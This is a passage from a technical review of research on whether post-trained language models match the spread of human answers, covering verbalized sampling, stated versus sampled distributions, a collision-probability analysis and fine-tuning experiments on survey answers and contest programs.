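Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied training examples would help, because SFT brings out preferences that the examples don't contain. The second round of SFT in Olmo 3 is evidence that examples do matter, since it restored about two fifths of the variety that the first round had removed. But DPO and reinforcement learning then reduced Instruct's variety from 62 to 34 percent of the base model's, slightly below Think's, so the gain from broader examples did not last to the end of training.

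## Prompting and fine-tuning a model to match a known human spread

Post-training can make an answer very unlikely without removing it from the model, so a different prompt might still bring it out. If the model gives answers in the wrong proportions, further training on human answers might correct them. Researchers have tried both, and the results are evidence on whether the mismatch with people is inherent in language models or depends on how people prompt and train them.

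### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who also described raters' preference for typical text, proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks the model for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. The user also tells the model to sample either from the full distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. The user repeats the request until there are enough responses. In the creative-writing tests, six requests produced 30 responses to each prompt. In other versions, the user asks the model to reason first, or to add five more responses in the same conversation.

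The argument for the method is that a narrow model gives its most typical response to any prompt. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a typical distribution, which should resemble the one the base model learned. The proof applies to a model that always gives its most probable response, so only experiments can show how well the method works in practice.

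One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". The three sample stories from the ordinary request all opened with a woman named Elara who had vanished, while those from verbalized sampling were about an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed at work. Measured by embedding distance, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied with verbalized sampling as with the ordinary request. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

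| | One response per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list without probabilities achieved 93 percent of the improvement for jokes but almost none of it for stories, so asking for probabilities can matter.

Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling after successive training stages of Tülu 3 70B. The base model's poems had a diversity of 45.4 percent. With the ordinary request, diversity fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept it at around 30 percent. After DPO, verbalized sampling preserved about two thirds of the base model's variety, compared with less than a quarter for the ordinary request. This is good evidence that much of the missing variety was still available in the trained model. The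 comparison was with the base model rather than human poets, so it doesn't show that the method matches human variety.

### Why a varied list is not a human distribution

When a model lists several answers in one output, the answers depend on one another, whereas different people answer independently. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability. As that probability rose, the frequency of "1" among first answers jumped abruptly instead of rising gradually. The second answer in the same output tended to offset the first. Similarly, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) attributes models' apparent ability to sample in batches to earlier answers influencing later ones.

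A list can therefore look varied even if the first answer is always the same. Suppose people choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model always answers A, so its TVD from people is 0.5. If the model lists all three when asked for three answers, and each counts equally, TVD falls to 0.17, but the answers are too evenly spread. If the model also stated an accurate probability for each answer, drawing one answer using those probabilities would remove the rest of the error. Most of the creative-writing results don't test this step, because they count every response equally.

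Instructing a model to sample from the tail moves its output even further from human frequencies. If 80 percent of people would compare time to a river, a request for metaphors with a probability below 0.10 should exclude the river. Such a request may suit someone looking for ideas, but it is unsuitable for simulating people.

The most direct comparison with human variability used PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Models played the potential donor, and Zhang and colleagues compared their donations with those in 200 human conversations. At each turn, the model wrote several replies with a probability for each, and a program picked one either at random or according to those probabilities. This brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a version of Llama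 3.1 8B fine-tuned on human replies, although GPT-4.1's language remained more complex than people's.

Another test used 40 questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state. The target was the frequency of each answer in RedPajama, a large training corpus. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the states, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the corpus frequencies. But people asked to name a state may not answer in proportion to how often the states appear in text. Smith and Levy found large differences between people's guesses and web text even for ordinary phrases.

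Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested plain requests for as many valid answers as possible. On 23 simple questions with a fixed set of answers, the best of 18 open models covered 97 percent of them. On open-ended requests from real users, the best model scored only 24 percent of the maximum, which required 50 different top-quality answers. Asking for all the answers in one prompt produced more variety than asking for one or two at a time. A model can list nearly every member of a small set, but that doesn't show how often it would choose each one.

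### The cost in quality

Zhang and colleagues found that the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered the quality of creative writing, though less in larger models. Later comparisons also found lower quality. In *Creative Priming* (2026), an automatic judge's average score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The models were told to sample from the tail, which may explain part of the drop. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had the highest novelty in every comparison and usually the lowest quality. Its models included Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which might have particular trouble with a complicated request because they are small.

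A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the text is less human, since people write bad jokes too. These studies therefore weaken the case for using verbalized sampling to get more good ideas, but they don't settle whether it brings a model closer to the human distribution.

### Stated distributions of opinion

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution of survey answers from a model: reading the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, having it write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asking it to state the percentage for each answer. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and a new survey about interest in 235 books. Every prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and some also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions.

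The table shows the average TVD from the human answers. The Claude models are the 2024 versions.

| | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Answer-letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The answer-letter probabilities did worse than an equal split between the answers, which ignores the question and would score 0.363. Raising the temperature to suit the task improved GPT-4's score to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469, so an overly sharp distribution does not fully explain Llama's errors.

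Stated percentages matched the human distribution most closely for every model. Sampling noise explains part of their advantage over the sequences, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. But noise can't explain why the gap was much larger for Claude Opus than for GPT-3.5. Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap, because models described opinions better than they simulated them.

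They showed the same gap with a biased coin. When the prompt stated the probability of heads, the model could state that number correctly, but the probability it assigned to the letter "H" was far from it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found similar failures in Gemini and Qwen3 models. Asked to choose evenly between left, right, up, down and fire, the models favored "up".

The stated percentages were still only moderately accurate. GPT-4's had an average TVD of 0.204 on the American questions, compared with 0.250 for people whom Meister and colleagues asked to estimate how others would answer. Narrowly beating people is a modest achievement, because they are poor judges of what their political opponents think. Real examples helped both models and people. When a prompt only named the group, simulated Democrats answered "very unlikely" to a question about reading a book 13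 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for real Democrats. Adding the group's answers to similar questions greatly reduced this error.

### Stated and sampled answers in CogGym

The gap persists in much newer models. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 psychological experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models. The experiments cover topics such as blame, the meaning of ambiguous remarks and the movement of objects. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers also tried a prompt that began "Do not answer as one participant" and asked for the distribution of answers a group of people would give.

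At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2's repeated answers had 72 percent of the variability of people's answers to the same question. The figure was 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 percent for Gemma 4 and 10 percent for Claude Opus.

Wu and colleagues compared both kinds of distribution for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the human distribution. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect match, and the table gives the median over experiments.

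| Experiments with | Stated distribution | Ten repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Images | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Video | 0.23 | 0.34 |

On text, two halves of the human participants differed from each other by 0.05 on average, while a uniform distribution over all possible answers, which ignores the question, differed from people by 0.28. Repeated sampling was about as far from people as the uniform distribution. Some of that distance is noise, because ten answers are a small sample, but more runs would reduce it only slightly for a model that repeats itself.

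A model's repeated answers can vary very little even if it predicts people's answers well. Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the best average scores for stated distributions on text (0.10), close to GPT-5.2's 0.11, but its repeated answers varied far less than GPT-5.2's.

More variation wouldn't correct every error, either. In one experiment, 11 participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. Wu and colleagues chose this example because the disagreement was severe, so it isn't typical. But it shows that a model's most common answer can be one that most people reject, and a wider spread around that answer would still match human judgments poorly.

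### Forecasting people and writing as they do

A stated distribution is a model's forecast of how people answer, while repeated sampling shows what the model itself produces. Wu and colleagues also distinguish the two measures, and use stated distributions to test how well models predict human variability. Hu and colleagues warn in their paper on miscalibration that stated probabilities are an unreliable substitute for sampling behavior.

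In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model named 35 destinations when asked once for a distribution of travel choices, but only two when asked 300 separate times for a single choice. The stated distribution had an entropy of about 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally popular destinations. The study judged the separate choices against the stated distribution, so this comparison doesn't show which was closer to the choices of real travellers.

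For questions with a short list of answers, a program can ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer, then draw answers at random in those proportions, as Meister and colleagues suggest. The drawn answers vary as much as the model's forecast for people, even though answers sampled directly from the model don't.

This solution has two limitations. First, correct percentages for each question don't guarantee realistic individuals, because drawing each answer separately would lose the connections between a person's opinions. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) makes the broader point in its title. Second, a model can't list every essay that people might write. It can offer five stories with probabilities, but any exact story is so improbable that a figure such as 0.08 can only describe a kind of story. The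 prompt doesn't define those kinds. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Zhang and colleagues checked the stated probabilities on closed sets, such as states, countries and programming languages, where this problem doesn't arise.

A lack of information about human variety therefore does not fully explain narrow sampling. Testing whether a model can learn to produce that variety itself requires changing the model.

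### Measuring repetition

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human answers can correct a model's variability. More human data should reduce the mismatch with human variability if the cause was too little data, but might not help if fine-tuning inherently narrows the model's answers.

Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution p, it is

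C(p) = Σ p²

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The ratio R = C(model)/C(people) is the one they used to compare survey answers, above 1 for a model that is too narrow and below 1 for one that is too spread out. Here are the values for the people, the narrow model and the spread-out model from the worked example at the start, with the spread-out model's leaked probability divided equally among twenty words.

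| | Probabilities of A, B and C | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.380 | 1 |
| Narrow model | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.512 | 1.35 |
| Spread-out model | 0.40, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.245 | 0.65 |

R measures only the amount of repetition. A model that swapped the probabilities of A and C would have an R of exactly 1, despite a TVD of 0.3. A long tail of bad answers also adds little to R, because squaring makes small probabilities negligible. If a model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.65, 0.10 and 0.05 and spread the remaining 0.20 over twenty other words, R would be 1.15. The model would count as too narrow even though a fifth of its answers were words that nobody gives.

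With a small human sample, C needs a correction so that nobody counts as agreeing with themselves. If five of ten people answer X, three answer Y and two answer Z, squaring the shares and adding them gives 0.38. But only 28 of the 90 ordered pairs of different people agree, which gives 0.31. Skobelev and colleagues use the calculation based on pairs. For texts that rarely match exactly, they replace the chance of a match with the average similarity between two answers.

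### How training errors change repetition

A model trained on a limited sample won't learn the human probabilities exactly. Imagine training many copies of it on different samples from the same population. Let b be the average error in an answer's probability over all the copies. The average excess in the collision probability is then

average C(q) − C(p) = variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

The variance measures how much the probabilities differ between copies, summed over the answers. Neither the variance nor the squared bias, Σ b², can be negative, so both make a model repeat itself more. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call the alignment term, is positive when the errors shift probability toward answers that are already popular and negative when they shift it from popular answers to unpopular ones.

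Suppose that people choose between two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

| Probabilities after training | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Excess in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 in half the copies, 0.5 and 0.5 in the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 in every copy | 0 | 0.02 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 in every copy | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

In the first row, the errors cancel out on average, but the copies still repeat themselves more than people do. Random error alone therefore tends to make a model too narrow. A model becomes too spread out only if the alignment term is negative and outweighs the other two terms, so limited training data can make a model either too narrow or too spread out.

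Skobelev and colleagues measured the three terms using two artificial languages with known probabilities. For each language, they trained 100 small networks at each of 100 sample sizes, or 10,000 networks in total. In the first language, the networks started from random settings, which spread probability over the whole vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. Their predictions were still too spread out after training on the smallest samples, but became too narrow with most larger ones.

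In the second language, the researchers first trained the networks to favor 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, the collision probability was about 4.5 times the correct value. Nearly all of this excess came from variance between the networks. The alignment term was negative at that point and was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, where it explained at most 31 percent of the excess. A model's starting preferences therefore affected how its variability changed, but didn't determine whether it ended up too narrow.

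### A limit on the error

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to the human distribution can't have the wrong amount of repetition. For any two distributions,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof relies on C being the probability that two independent answers match. The TVD between two distributions is the largest difference in any event's probability under them, so the difference in C can't exceed the TVD between pairs of human answers and pairs of model answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that TVD is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence for pairs. Because the two answers in a pair are independent, this divergence is twice the one for single answers, so the difference in C is at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

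KL divergence is the amount by which a model's prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. As the loss approaches that minimum, the model's level of repetition must approach the human level, so training on human answers does not inherently keep the model's answers less varied than people's.

The bound is often far above the actual error. For the narrow model in the worked example, KL is 0.43, which gives a bound of 0.66, but the actual difference is 0.13. The bound soon becomes useless for long texts because the KL divergence adds up over the tokens. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which gives a bound of about 2.2, even though two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

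The bound on the ratio R is even looser when human answers rarely repeat. If two people's answers match one time in a million and KL is 0.01, the bound allows the model a collision probability of up to about 0.1, or 100,000 times the human value. The theorem is therefore informative for survey answers and single words, but it barely limits exact repetition in essays.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

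The second experiment used the three opinion surveys and four small assistants described earlier. Skobelev and colleagues added weights to each model, equal to less than 1 percent of its total, and trained those weights on individual people's answers. The table shows the median R on the General Social Survey, including its highest value across all amounts of training data.

| | Before training | Highest during the experiment | With all the data |
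|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |

Across all three surveys, three of the four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended between 0.99 and 1.02. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started near the human level, became much too narrow with too little data, and then recovered.

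The models also learned which answers people preferred. After training on all the data, their median TVD from people fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11, but this comparison included people whose answers were in the training data. For people whose answers played no part in training, the median fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Some groups in this second comparison had as few as five answers per question, so noise probably explains much of the remaining distance.

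When the researchers stopped training before the models began to overfit, about 3,000 answers were enough to keep the median ratio within 10 percent of 1. On the General Social Survey, that is only about eight answers per question, far too few to reveal each demographic group's opinions, so the models probably learned something more general about how much people disagree. Their TVD continued to fall with larger samples, so they needed more data to learn the details.

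The strictest test used new people but familiar questions, whereas a researcher planning a survey needs to know how people will answer questions nobody has asked yet. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned models to predict the distribution of answers directly, using 3,362 questions and 70,000 combinations of a question and a group. This reduced the gap between models and people by up to 46 percent compared with other methods. The improvement extended to surveys and groups outside the training data, so it isn't limited to familiar questions, but even the largest reduction left more than half of the gap.

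### Fine-tuning on human programs

The third experiment tested longer outputs, using programs people submitted to programming contests. Exact matches are rare here, so Skobelev and colleagues compared structure. They converted each program into a tree of its operations, ignoring comments and variable names, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Similarity is one minus the ratio of this count to the total number of elements in both trees. Two trees with 34 elements each that differ by two changes have a similarity of 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

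Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers discarded any that weren't valid Python. The table shows the median ratio for the same problems before and after training, along with the share of valid programs.

| | R before | R after | Valid before | Valid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
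| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |

Fine-tuning made the narrowest model more varied and both Qwen models less varied, as one would expect if it moves models toward the variability of the training data. It had almost no effect on Gemma 2 because that model was already close to 1.

The starting values for the Qwen models are uncertain. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning by default, and only 14 percent of its outputs were valid programs, so its starting ratio is based on a small and perhaps unusual selection. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Wrong programs may differ in ways that correct ones don't, so matching the human ratio doesn't show that the models found the same range of solutions.

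### What fine-tuning requires

Both experiments with human data used small models and trained each one for a narrow task. Neither tested whether a large assistant could learn human variability in open conversation while keeping its other abilities. The method also requires a sample from the population the model is meant to match. A model trained on contest programs learns how contest participants write code, which may differ from how professionals write it.

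For most open-ended writing, no such sample of human responses exists. A developer who wanted an assistant's metaphors for time to match people's would need metaphors from many people, plus human responses to enough other requests for the model to generalize. Those people would also have to write without a chatbot's help.

Later training could also undo the gain, as happened after the second round of SFT in Olmo 3. The result about unlimited data applies to training that imitates human answers. Skobelev and colleagues point out that preference optimization has a different optimum, which need not match human variability even with unlimited data. A developer could fine-tune on human answers last, but then the model would also learn the errors and poor writing that earlier stages had made less likely.
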